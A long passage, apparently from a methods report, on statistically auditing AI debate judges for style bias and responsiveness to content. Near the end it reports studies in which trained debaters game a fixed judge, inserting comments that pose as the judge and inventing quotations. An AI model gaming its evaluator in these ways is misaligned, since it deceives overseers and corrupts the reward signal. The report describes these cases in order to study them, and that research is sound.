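Norman and colleagues also report a "verbosity bias" below 0.011 for all 21 judges, measured as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the verdict, under one set of instructions. This measure could miss a preference for length that is offset by the poorer content of some long answers. The figure is also surprisingly low. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the people who labelled this dataset chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons, and the 21 judges matched human labels 79%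 to 85% of the time when people had not declared a tie. Even judges with no length bias of their own should therefore have shown some correlation with length. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that verbosity bias is solved, and an auditor of debate judges still has to test for it directly.

### Testing 26 against 10

McNemar's test asks whether the changed verdicts lean to one side more than chance would explain. It ignores the 164 debates with the same winner both times. If bullets have no effect on average, each of the other 36 verdicts is equally likely to have moved towards the bullets or away from them. The test statistic is

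> (26 − 10)² / (26 + 10) = 7.1

and the corresponding p-value is about 0.008. With few changed verdicts, the auditor should calculate the chance of the split directly, as for 36 tosses of a fair coin. Here that gives 0.011. Either way, luck is an unlikely explanation.

The p-value does not tell a developer how large the shift might be, so the audit should also give an interval. With b verdicts moving towards the perturbed side, c moving away and n debates, the standard error of the shift per perturbation is

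> √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / 2n

For the 200 debates, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 1.1 to 6.9 points. The audit has shown that bullets help, but a shift of 1 point and a shift of nearly 7 could have very different consequences for training.

### How many debates an audit needs

Before starting, the auditor can estimate how many debates it would take to detect a given shift:

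> n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / (2s)²

Here f is the expected flip rate and s is the shift per perturbation, both as fractions. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. The 2 appears because the two copies differ by twice the shift. With an 18% flip rate, n is about 880 for a shift of 2 points and about 220 for a shift of 4 points, so the audit of 200 debates had slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting the shift it found.

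Collecting more votes on each copy reduces the noise, up to a limit. With k votes per copy, the 0.18 in the formula becomes 0.06 + 0.12/k. More votes average out the 0.12, which is the repeat baseline, but not the 0.06, which comes from real differences between the copies. Eight votes per copy bring the total down to 0.075, so the auditor needs about 370 debates instead of 880. This takes about 5,900 verdicts instead of 1,760, but verdicts from an AI judge are cheap, and using fewer debates reduces the more expensive work of having people check each altered argument.

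Human judges need a larger study because one person cannot give independent verdicts on both versions of a debate. If each person judges one debate and verdicts are split about evenly, detecting a 2-point shift takes about 2,450 people for each version, or 4,900 in all.

The same formula gives the smallest shift that a finished audit had an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 4.2 points for the 200 debates. Bellibatlu and colleagues made this calculation for each judge on each task and found that 36 of 87 usable estimates were smaller than the effect the test could reliably detect. They classed those results as uninformative, not as evidence of no effect.

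An auditor should fix the number of debates beforehand. One who checks the results every few debates and stops at the first significant one will find shifts that are not there. In Zhang and Yang's study, one comparison looked significant after nine proposals but no longer did at the planned sample of 20.

### Debates that share a question

These formulas treat debates as independent, but four debates on the same question may respond to bullets similarly. If the shifts in those debates have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and 880 debates carry about as much information as 460 independent ones. Only correlation between the effects of the bullets matters here. A question on which A always has the better case doesn't increase the variance in this way, because A's advantage is present in both copies of each debate.

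To allow for this, the auditor can use a cluster bootstrap, resampling whole questions with replacement, recalculating the shift a few thousand times and taking the interval from the spread of the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled items this way, then checked their results again by source because their 250 relevance items came from only 50 topics. None of their pooled conclusions changed.

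Grouping the judges by developer changed the conclusions. Seven of the 25 judges came from one developer, and models with similar training may have the same weaknesses. Treating the judges as independent had made the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. After the correction, the losses from rewording were still clearly above the 2-point threshold for coherence and factuality, but not for preference and relevance. An auditor needs this correction to make a claim about AI judges in general, but not to report on one particular judge.

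Several human judges usually read the same debate. Five verdicts on each of 100 debates give more information than one verdict on each, but less than 500 verdicts on separate debates. If each judge also reads several debates, one judge's preference for bullet points affects all of that judge's verdicts. A regression can include separate terms for the question, the debate and the judge, but it cannot make up for having too few questions. The Brown University study had 369 participants but only four detective stories, too few to show how much the shift varies from story to story.

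### Several perturbations and missing verdicts

An auditor who tests five perturbations at the 5% level has up to a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and none of the perturbations has an effect. Holm's correction keeps that chance at 5% or less. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. For example:

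| Perturbation | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 0.008 | 0.010 | Shift detected |
| Jargon | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Shift detected |
| Padding | 0.020 | 0.0167 | Not detected, stop here |
| Formal register | 0.030 | – | Not detected |
| Word order | 0.600 | – | Not detected |

Without the correction, the auditor would also have counted padding and formal register as detected. The correction covers only the perturbations in the list, so if the auditor tried 40 rewrites and reported the five with the largest effects, the list would have to include all 40.

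Missing verdicts can produce a shift by themselves. A judge may refuse to choose, or reach its length limit before naming a winner. Suppose the program that reads the answers records a missing verdict as a win for B, and verdicts are missing in 6% of the copies where A has bullets and 2% of those where B has them. If A would have won half of the debates with missing verdicts, A's win rate falls by 3 percentage points in the first set and 1 in the second, and the audit shows a 1-point shift against bullets that is unrelated to the judge's preference.

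Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recorded refusals and malformed answers separately from verdicts. They also gave every judge the same generous output limit, because a tight limit can cut an answer off mid-sentence and leave a fragment that a program wrongly parses as a verdict. On the relevance task, one Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of the time and gave malformed answers 22.4% of the time, so its results for that task are weak evidence of how sensitive it is to wording.

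Discarding the failures is safer than guessing, but still risky if one version causes more of them. The auditor can rerun the failed prompts, report the failure rate for each version, and then calculate the shift under the most extreme assumptions about any results still missing. In 200 debates, eight missing pairs could move the shift by up to 2 points in either direction.

### Why "no significant shift" does not show robustness

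Suppose a developer audits a judge with only 50 debates. Six verdicts move towards the bullets and three move away. The estimated shift is 3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 8.8 points and a p-value well above 0.05. The developer reports no significant sensitivity to bullets, but the audit was too small to detect a shift larger than the one found in the 200 debates. A smaller audit would have been even more likely to "pass" the judge.

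Equivalence testing requires the developer to show that the shift is small. The auditor first declares an equivalence margin, say 2 points for each perturbation, then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a shift of +2 points or more and the other to rule out a shift of −2 points or less. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

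The following invented audits all have a flip rate of 18%. The p-values come from McNemar's test, and a shift counts as detected if it is significant at the 5% level.

| Debates | Towards / away | Shift (points) | 90% interval | Shift detected? | Shown to be within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 / 3 | 3.0 | −1.9 to 7.9 | No | No |
| 200 | 26 / 10 | 4.0 | 1.6 to 6.4 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 92 / 88 | 0.2 | −0.9 to 1.3 | No | Yes |
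| 10,000 | 950 / 850 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

The audits with 50 and 1,000 debates both found "no significant shift", but only the larger one supports a claim of robustness. With 10,000 debates, the auditor can detect a shift and still show that it is too small to matter.

If the true shift is zero, an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin takes about

> (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.18 / 0.04² ≈ 960 debates

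The 0.04 is twice the margin, again because the two copies differ by twice the shift. A judge with a true shift of 1 point would need about 2,800 debates to pass as reliably, because the interval has to fit into the 1 point left between the shift and the margin. To claim that a judge is robust to all five perturbations, the auditor can test each at the 5% level without Holm's correction, since every test has to succeed. But this makes the claim harder to establish. If the tests are independent and the judge has an 80% chance of passing each, it has a 33% chance of passing all five.

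An auditor can make a similar mistake when comparing a judge before and after debiasing. Suppose the audit of 200 debates gives a shift of 4 points before (p = 0.008) and 2.5 points after (p = 0.09). The shift is no longer significant, but the drop of 1.5 points has a 95% interval of roughly −2.5 to 5.5 if the errors in the two audits are independent. To test whether debiasing helped, the auditor should calculate the change for each debate and put an interval around the average change.

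### Choosing the margin

The auditor should set the margin before seeing any results, based on the consequences of a shift. If the judge's votes set a debater's reward, a 2-point shift changes that reward by an average of 0.02 per debate. The developer has to decide whether that is small compared with what a debater gains by making a better argument. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tests AI decisions about hiring, lending and triage for demographic bias. It declared margins of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions in advance, and reports the smallest effect each test could detect.

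A margin chosen after seeing the data supports a weaker claim. Zhang and Yang had not set margins beforehand for several of their null results, so they calculated the smallest margin each result would have passed. They call these margins exclusion bounds. The data rule out effects at least that large, but nobody had declared in advance that smaller effects would be harmless. In one replication the bound was 0.43 standard deviations, which is so wide that they advise reading the result as inconclusive.

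*Judging a Review by its Cover* combines tests for a shift with tests for equivalence. It examines 29 metrics that AI judges use to score peer reviews of scientific papers on qualities such as depth and constructiveness. Language models produced 4,044 rewrites of 674 human reviews, meant to change the wording but keep the assessment. Annotators compared 50 pairs, and in 94% of their answers they judged that both versions gave the paper's author equivalent feedback.

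With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the rewrites' scores differed significantly on 23 of the 29 metrics, and seven metrics passed the equivalence test. Only "relevance alignment" did both, with a detectable rise of 0.012 on a scale from zero to five, well within its margin. "Comprehensiveness", on the same scale, rose by 0.383, nearly five times its margin. The other six metrics that passed showed no significant change. No metric failed both tests, a result that would have left its robustness undecided. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 24 of the 29 metrics were classified the same way.

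The study set each margin at 0.2 standard deviations of the differences in score between originals and rewrites. This lets one rule cover metrics with different scales, but it gives a noisier judge a wider margin. For the 200 debates, the margin would be 4.2 points per perturbation, so a shift of 4 points would count as negligible. For a judge that flipped half of its verdicts at random, the margin would be about 7 points. A debate auditor doesn't need this rule, because verdict shifts are already in percentage points.

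The 4,044 pairs are also not independent, because each review has about six rewrites. If the judge scored an original only once and happened to give it a low score, all six rewrites would look better by comparison. If every score were equally noisy, this alone would make the 4,044 pairs equivalent to about 1,160 independent ones. The largest shifts would remain convincing, but some borderline classifications might change.

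### A null result on 24 texts

Zhang and Yang ran a small experiment that shows what an interval adds to a null result. They had found that Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, two versions of an open model, scored some proposals very differently. To see whether length or style caused the gaps, they had another model edit the 24 proposals with the most unusual ones. One edit shortened the text but kept its technical claims, and the other removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis. Both versions of Gemma then scored the originals and the edits three times.

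Shortening changed the size of the gap by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.21), and removing the hedging and emphasis changed it by 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.15). With only 24 texts, a lack of statistical significance would not by itself show that these changes were small. The intervals rule out changes much above 0.2 standard deviations, but smaller ones remain possible.

This does not show that either judge was robust to the edits. The outcome was the gap between the two judges' scores, which would have stayed the same if shortening a proposal had raised both scores by a full point. An audit of residual sensitivity would compare each judge's scores for the edited and original text. Removing hedges can also change the content of a claim, so even a large effect would have been hard to interpret.

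### False patterns from bounded scales

Some judges rate each side on a fixed scale, and the side with the higher rating wins. The ends of the scale can make a bias seem to depend on the quality of the argument. Suppose a judge rates arguments from 1 to 5 and adds one point for bullet points whenever the scale allows it. Weak arguments go from 2 to 3. Half of the strong arguments go from 4 to 5, but the other half already have a 5 and stay there. The judge has the same bias towards both, but the average gain is 1 point for weak arguments and 0.5 for strong ones because ratings stop at 5. An auditor may wrongly conclude from these averages that the judge is more easily swayed when an argument is weak.

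*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who become attached to them, had a similar problem at the bottom of its scale, where one of its two AI judges rarely gave the lowest score, zero. That judge gave control conversations an average of 1.207, compared with 0.289 from the other judge. Since the benchmark measures how far scores rise above the controls, the higher baseline reduced or reversed the effects. The problem was worst for the Claude models, whose control scores had been lowest. The two judges still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, so *CoMPASS* treats the order as its main finding and the sizes of the effects as specific to one judge.

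An auditor can check for such artefacts by repeating the analysis without the ratings near the ends of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this in a study of how earlier scores affect an AI judge's ratings. Ratings that started close to the maximum fell more, which suggested that the scale's upper limit might be responsible. But ratings that started further from the maximum still fell by an average of 0.227 points (95% interval 0.098 to 0.343), so the limit could not fully explain the drop.

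The number of steps on a scale also affects how sensitive a judge appears, because more possible answers give it more ways to be inconsistent. In *JudgeSense*, coherence was the only task with five possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the effect of rewording fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, so most of the apparent difference between coherence and the other tasks had come from the scale.

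A judge may also use only a small part of its scale. Zhang and Yang found that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, even though it wrote different comments on each. Almost any change of style would leave such scores unchanged, so the auditor should look at the distribution of ratings before interpreting a small shift.

Asking the judge to pick a winner avoids the limits of a rating scale, but the probability of winning is also bounded. The same change in log-odds therefore changes that probability by more percentage points in a close debate than in a lopsided one. A debater does gain more from bullet points in the close debate, but this does not show that the judge is more biased there. Before claiming that, an auditor should check whether the effect is also larger in log-odds.

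False interactions can also arise when the groups contain different material. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found an apparent interaction between applicants' race and the wording of the judge's instructions. It disappeared in a comparison of the same applications across conditions, where the estimates were −0.01 and −0.02 rating points and the intervals stayed within 0.08 of zero. A debate audit can guard against this problem by applying the same perturbations to strong and weak arguments on the same questions. Otherwise, a difference between the questions could look like an effect of argument quality.

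## Why a judge must also respond when the argument changes

A judge that always picks side A would pass any audit of its sensitivity to presentation. Bullets, jargon and padding would never change its verdict, so its flip rate and verdict shift would both be zero, but it would be useless. Testing it on debates with known answers would reveal the problem, because B is sometimes right. A judge that decides from the question alone and ignores the debate would be harder to detect. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was usually right before it had read the debate. If it had kept to those choices whatever the debaters wrote, it would have looked both accurate and robust.

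An audit therefore also needs edits that change the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues describe a judge by two numbers, one for each kind of edit:

> S = share of content-neutral edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same

> R = share of edits that change the correct verdict after which the judge's verdict changes too

S measures invariance and equals one minus the flip rate. R measures content responsiveness, which Chen and colleagues call construct sensitivity. A good judge scores close to 1 on both. The judge that always picks A has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have S = 0 and R = 1, and one that tossed a coin would average 0.5 on both.

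Chen and colleagues credit these two tests to *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method for testing language-processing models. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the model's output. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For a model that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, replacing the name of the city would test invariance, and adding "the soup was cold" would test whether the label becomes more negative.

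R measures whether the verdict changes, but not whether it changes to the correct side. A judge that picked the wrong side every time would have S = 1 and R = 1, because its verdict would stay the same or change exactly when the correct verdict did. The auditor therefore also has to report accuracy on the original debates.

### Why neither number can replace the other

Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can have any combination of S and R between 0 and 1. S and R are measured on different edits, so they can construct a judge that keeps its verdict with one probability after content-neutral edits and changes it with an unrelated probability after edits that change the content. A developer could raise S to 1 for every known feature of style without learning anything about R. For the same reason, the very small verbosity bias that Norman and colleagues report for 21 judges is no evidence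 that those judges notice a missing fact.

The proof only shows what is possible. The constructed judge has access to the type of each edit, which no real judge has, and in practice more careful reading might improve both S and R. But a developer still has to measure R, because it is not guaranteed to rise with S.

Combining the two numbers into one score can hide the problem. If an auditor weights S at 70% and R at 30%, the judge that always picks A scores 0.70, while a judge with S = 0.80 and R = 0.40 scores 0.68. Any pass mark that the second judge meets is also met by the first, which ignores the debate.

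Chen and colleagues go further than their argument supports when they conclude that no score that rises with both numbers can separate a valid judge from a degenerate one. The lower of the two numbers is such a score, and it is zero both for a judge that never changes its verdict and for one that always does. It still loses information, because a judge that overreacts to changes in style (S = 0.95, R = 0.40) gets the same score as one that misses changes in the argument (S = 0.40, R = 0.95). Chen and colleagues' own rule is to report R only alongside S, and to treat R as uninterpretable if S falls below a minimum set in advance.

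Accuracy on an existing test set is not a safe substitute for R either, because a judge may be able to find many of the right answers from style. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and fragments of words. The best of these agreed with the labels on 62.4% of pairs in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and with 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Fragments of words carry some content, so these figures do not measure style alone. But always choosing the shorter answer, which ignores content entirely, would be right on 59.7% of RewardBench pairs.

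### Comparing judges at the same invariance

When a judge gives a rating, such as a score from 0 to 10, instead of a verdict, the auditor has to choose a cut-off for how much an edit must change the rating to count as a response. With a low cut-off, the auditor detects small responses to real changes in the argument, but also counts small changes in the rating caused by style.

| Cut-off | X: S | X: R | Y: S | Y: R |
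|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 points | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 points | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

If X's developer uses a cut-off of 1 point and Y's developer uses 3, X has an R of 0.80 and Y has an R of 0.40, so X looks twice as responsive. When the auditor sets both cut-offs to 2 points, S is 0.90 for both judges, but Y responds to 70% of the real changes and X to only 45%. Y does at least as well as X on both measures at every cut-off, and looked worse only because the developers chose different defaults.

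Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges at matched invariance. They could not adjust the models' internals, so they had each model give a grade on a fixed scale and applied the cut-off themselves. An auditor of debate judges could similarly apply a cut-off to the share of votes that A wins over repeated runs. Some judges spread their ratings more widely than others, so a single cut-off is generally not enough, and the auditor has to find the one at which each judge reaches the required S.

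### Seven judges and 342 edited claims

Chen and colleagues applied this method to the edited scientific sentences that their three annotators had checked. Of the edits that passed the check, 96 were content-neutral and 246 overstated the evidence. Of these overstatements, 116 widened the claim, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", and 130 made it firmer, for example by deleting "may". The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90.

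| Judge | S | R | R, widened claims | R, firmer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
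| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the neutral edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the overstatements. S alone does not distinguish Nemotron from DeepSeek, because both changed their verdict on 9 of the 96 neutral edits, but Nemotron responded to nearly twice as many overstatements.

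The matching is loose for the other judges, since S ranges from 0.906 to 0.979. Llama 4 Scout might have caught more overstatements if a lower cut-off had brought its S down to 0.91. Some judges also had few usable cut-offs, and GLM-4.7 Flash had only two.

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest R, 0.561, but gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. Random variation is unlikely to explain the high R, because it would also have affected the neutral edits, and Haiku changed its verdict on only 8.3% of those.

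All seven judges noticed widened claims more often than firmer ones, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The average gap was 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). Judges were worst at noticing a removed hedge, with an R of 0.210. They were best at noticing a stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some", and an extension to a neighbouring field, both at 0.445. But they noticed the removal of a stated condition, which counts as making a claim firmer, 37.9% of the time, more often than two of the four kinds of widening.

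These results may not carry over to debates. The judges read single sentences, with no opponent to point out that a "may" had disappeared. An opponent's objection could raise R, while a long transcript could lower it by making a small change harder to notice. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so a stronger judge might do much better. Chen and colleagues excluded padding and elaboration, so the mean S of 0.945 covers only formatting, register and word order. A judge with a strong preference for long answers could still have scored well.

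Two tests that matter for debate are also missing. Chen and colleagues predict that taking a vote over several runs or several judges would raise S but leave R unchanged. They had not tested this. Their abstract reports that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overstatement, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not run.

### A stricter instruction about ties

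Instructing a judge to reduce its bias can improve S but also lower R. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* when they told a judge to be stricter about declaring ties. Dark current is the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness, and the paper uses the term for a judge's preference between two empty or identical answers.

*Auditing Debate Judges for Residual Sensitivity to Presentation* also measures preferences between answers that are equally good but worded differently. The judge saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders is responding to the wording, while one that always picks whichever answer comes first is responding to position. A plain count of non-tied verdicts mixes the two. Llama-3.1-8B often preferred one of two identical answers, and its choices between equally good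 answers conflicted when the order changed. Qwen2.5-32B passed the test with identical answers and had only a weak preference for position.

To measure responsiveness, Usami and colleagues wrote answers to ten tasks, each with a checklist of five required points. Each answer to a task made all the points of the next weaker answer plus one more, so the better of any two was known. They kept the answers to each task within about 7% of one another in length, so a judge would gain little by preferring longer text.

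Under the ordinary instruction, Qwen2.5-32B preferred one of two equally good answers in 25.8% of comparisons. The strict instruction reduced this to zero. But when one answer had one more required point than the other, the share of correct choices fell from 94% to 50%, and all the comparisons it no longer got right became ties. The judge could still find the better answer when the two differed by all five points. If the audit had tested only invariance, the strict instruction would have looked like a complete success.

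In a revised version of the paper, Usami and colleagues compared an ordinary instruction with a strict one on 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a later edition of the same test set. They presented each pair of answers in both orders, so the counts below are out of 204 verdicts. "Correct" means the judge chose the answer labeled better in the benchmark.

| Judge | Correct, ordinary | Correct, strict | Ties, ordinary | Ties, strict |
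|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 168 | 120 | 1 | 67 |
| Qwen3.6 | 178 | 162 | 3 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8 | 185 | 183 | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 182 | 177 | 12 | 15 |

The two judges at the bottom of the table lost very little, so the harm from a strict instruction depends on the judge. Even for Qwen2.5-32B, the instruction reduced wrong choices by 19, from 35 to 16, but it also added 66 ties. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong choice does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a tie.

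Debate judges usually have to name a winner, so a judge that has become too cautious can't declare a tie. If it votes several times on each debate, it might split its votes evenly instead. Its vote share would then hardly change when a debater adds bullet points, or even a decisive fact.

### The RAND tests of stability and discrimination

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges for both invariance and responsiveness a few months before Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, earlier work had tested invariance but never responsiveness. It did not, however, ask several annotators to decide blind whether each edit changed the correct verdict. The tool, built at the research organisation RAND, takes answers with known labels and alters them. Some alterations change the layout, wording or length but keep the label. Others reverse the label, for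 example by rewriting a safe answer so that it clearly breaks the rules.

Four judges evaluated answers from two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and scored school essays from PERSUADE from 1 to 6. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the judges.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
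| Spacing and indentation (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Reversed label | 50.0% | 63.3% | – |

On FORTRESS, the judges did worst when the label was reversed, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that judges are more stable than responsive. On HarmBench, they did slightly better when the label was reversed than when the spacing changed. No judge did best on all three benchmarks. Averaged over the tests, Llama 4 Maverick led on FORTRESS (78.8%) and HarmBench (73.9%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro led on PERSUADE (53.2%) but came last on FORTRESS (63.5%). On FORTRESS, HarmBench and PERSUADE, GPT-4o averaged 70.0%, 62.3% and 48.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.4%, 60.5% and 37.3%.

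Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of formatting do more damage than changes of meaning, but their scores do not establish this. A judge that gives the same wrong label to the original and the reformatted text fails the formatting test, even though its label did not change. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time when the text was unchanged, so their low scores after a change of spacing are not evidence that spacing mattered. Dev and colleagues also chose only ten items from each of these benchmarks, so a single item can move a judge's score by 10 percentage points.

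Results on their fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, show why an auditor should change the content in both directions. The judges read records of an AI agent carrying out a task and decided whether the agent had broken the rules. Dev and colleagues introduced a violation in 16 records and moved the agent's conduct towards compliance in another 16. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 violations and misjudged 1 corrected record, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 violations and misjudged 4 corrected records. A judge that always reported a violation would have scored 100% on the introduced violations and zero on the corrections.

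### A matched set for the bridge debate

An auditor can combine both kinds of edit by preparing several versions of the same debate. Suppose the rules require closing any bridge with a girder crack of more than 3 mm. Both debaters accept the inspection report's description of the crack's growth as "possible but not confirmed". B argues that the bridge can stay open because traffic is light. Under the judge's instructions, A has the burden of proof and wins only if its account of the report is accurate and enough to require closure.

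| Version | A's argument | Correct winner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The report records a 4 mm crack in the north girder. The crack may be growing. | A |
| Restyled | The same two sentences as bullets | A |
| Key fact removed | The report records a crack in the north girder. The crack may be growing. | B |
| Claim overstated | The report records a 4 mm crack in the north girder. The crack is growing. | B |

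Without the crack's size, A has not shown that the crack exceeds the limit. The overstated version contradicts the line that both sides accepted, so it fails the accuracy requirement. The judge's instructions must include that requirement from the start. Without it, A would need only to show that the bridge must close. The 4 mm crack would still be enough for that, so A would still deserve to win and the edit would not count towards R.

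Removing the key fact also makes the argument two words shorter, so a judge that merely prefers longer text might turn against A and seem responsive. The auditor can check for this with a version that is equally short but keeps the fact:

> The report records a 4 mm north girder crack. The crack may be growing.

If the judge picks A on the original, there are eight possible combinations of responses to the other versions.

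| Restyled | Fact removed | Overstated | What it would mean for a debiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Changes | Changes | It ignores the style and follows the argument |
| Same | Changes | Same | It notices missing evidence but not exaggeration |
| Same | Same | Changes | It notices exaggeration but does not hold A to the burden of proof |
| Same | Same | Same | It may be ignoring A's argument altogether |
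| Changes | Changes | Changes | It may be reacting to any edit |
| Changes | Changes | Same | Bullets still matter, and its response to the missing fact may be a reaction to any deletion |
| Changes | Same | Changes | Bullets still matter, and its response to the exaggeration may be a reaction to any rewording |
| Changes | Same | Same | It responds to style and not to substance |

One debate is not enough to place a judge in this table, because any of the changes could be due to chance. The auditor needs such a set for many debates, with B's argument altered in half of them, and should report S, one R for removed facts, and another for overstatements. With 100 debates, an R of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

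Each debiasing method can lower R in a different way. A judge told to ignore tone may treat the difference between "may be growing" and "is growing" as a matter of tone. If training only rewards a judge for giving the same verdict on two restyled versions, a judge that always picks A earns the maximum reward, so the training pairs should include some on which the verdict ought to change. A program that rewrites both sides in a uniform style may drop the "may" from the original argument, and the judge would then receive the same text for the original and the overstated version. The auditor can detect this by comparing the rewritten texts.

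## Whether audit results predict robustness to trained debaters

Suppose an audit has shown that bullets, jargon, padding, formal register and changes of word order each shift a judge's verdicts by less than an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. The developer now wants to train debaters against this judge. They will become optimized debaters, meaning debaters that someone has trained or selected to win the judge's verdict. To conclude that the judge is safe to use, the developer needs a longer argument than the audit alone provides:

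1. Each style in the audit moves verdicts by less than 2 points on average.
2. The audit included the styles that an optimized debater will find.
3. A debater can't gain much more than these averages by choosing when to use each style.
4. Styles with small separate effects also have a small effect when combined.
5. The judge reacts to style during training as it did during the audit.
6. So an optimized debater will gain little from presentation.

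The audit establishes only the first statement. The next four are assumptions, and there are reasons to doubt all of them.

### Styles that appear during training

When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems against the judge alone, it began to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. An audit limited to length, tone and formatting would not have tested for these comments.

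Adding a critic largely stopped the solver from doing this, but the critic began using bold type and capitals and demanding that the judge reject the solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", as Kenton and colleagues describe in their blog post about the work. The researchers usually prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because conceding earned it less reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic also invented quotations from the solution. Even a complete audit of presentation would miss these, because they change the content.

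Some evidence suggests that auditing a few styles is informative about others. *VoirDire* uses rewrites to make a panel's combined score less sensitive to style. In one test, the adjustment was based on three kinds of formatting, such as numbered sections and icons, and the panel then scored answers with a different kind of rich formatting. The adjustment achieved 72% to 81% of the improvement that came from using the test's own rewrites. On answers with added references, which have little in common with formatting on the surface, it achieved 91% to 103%. Adjustments based on references achieved 60% to 75% of the corresponding improvement on formatting.

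Judges' responses to different styles therefore seem to overlap. But nobody had searched for rewrites that the adjusted panel would still reward, and training does search for them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit unless something in the training process prevents it.

A fixed judge can also behave differently as the texts it reads change. Kenton and colleagues never updated their judge, but when the solver trained without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A judge that ignores bold type when it works through a problem in detail may be swayed by it when it skims. An auditor can check for this by repeating the audit on speeches from partway through training. If the developer retrains the judge, the old audit no longer applies.

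### The best style, not the average one

Suppose 20 styles have true effects that average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Some help a debater and others hurt it. An auditor who averages over the styles will report a shift of about zero, but a debater can use the best one. If the effects are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of the 20 has an expected effect of

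> 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points

where 1.87 is the expected value of the largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected best effect grows slowly with the number of styles:

| Styles available | Expected effect of the best one (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 |

An auditor who tests five of the 20 styles has a 75% chance of missing the most effective one. If the auditor instead tests all 20 and reports the largest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high. If each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, the largest will average 6.3 points, while the true effect of that style will average 5.0. The auditor can correct this by measuring that style again on new debates.

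If the auditor has instead shown that all 20 styles have average effects within 2 points of zero, a debater that uses one style in every debate can gain no more than 2 points. But this limit does not apply to a debater that chooses a style for each debate. If every style had an average effect of zero, but its effect varied between debates with a standard deviation of 4 points, a debater that always knew which style would work best in each debate would gain 1.87 × 4 = 7.5 points.

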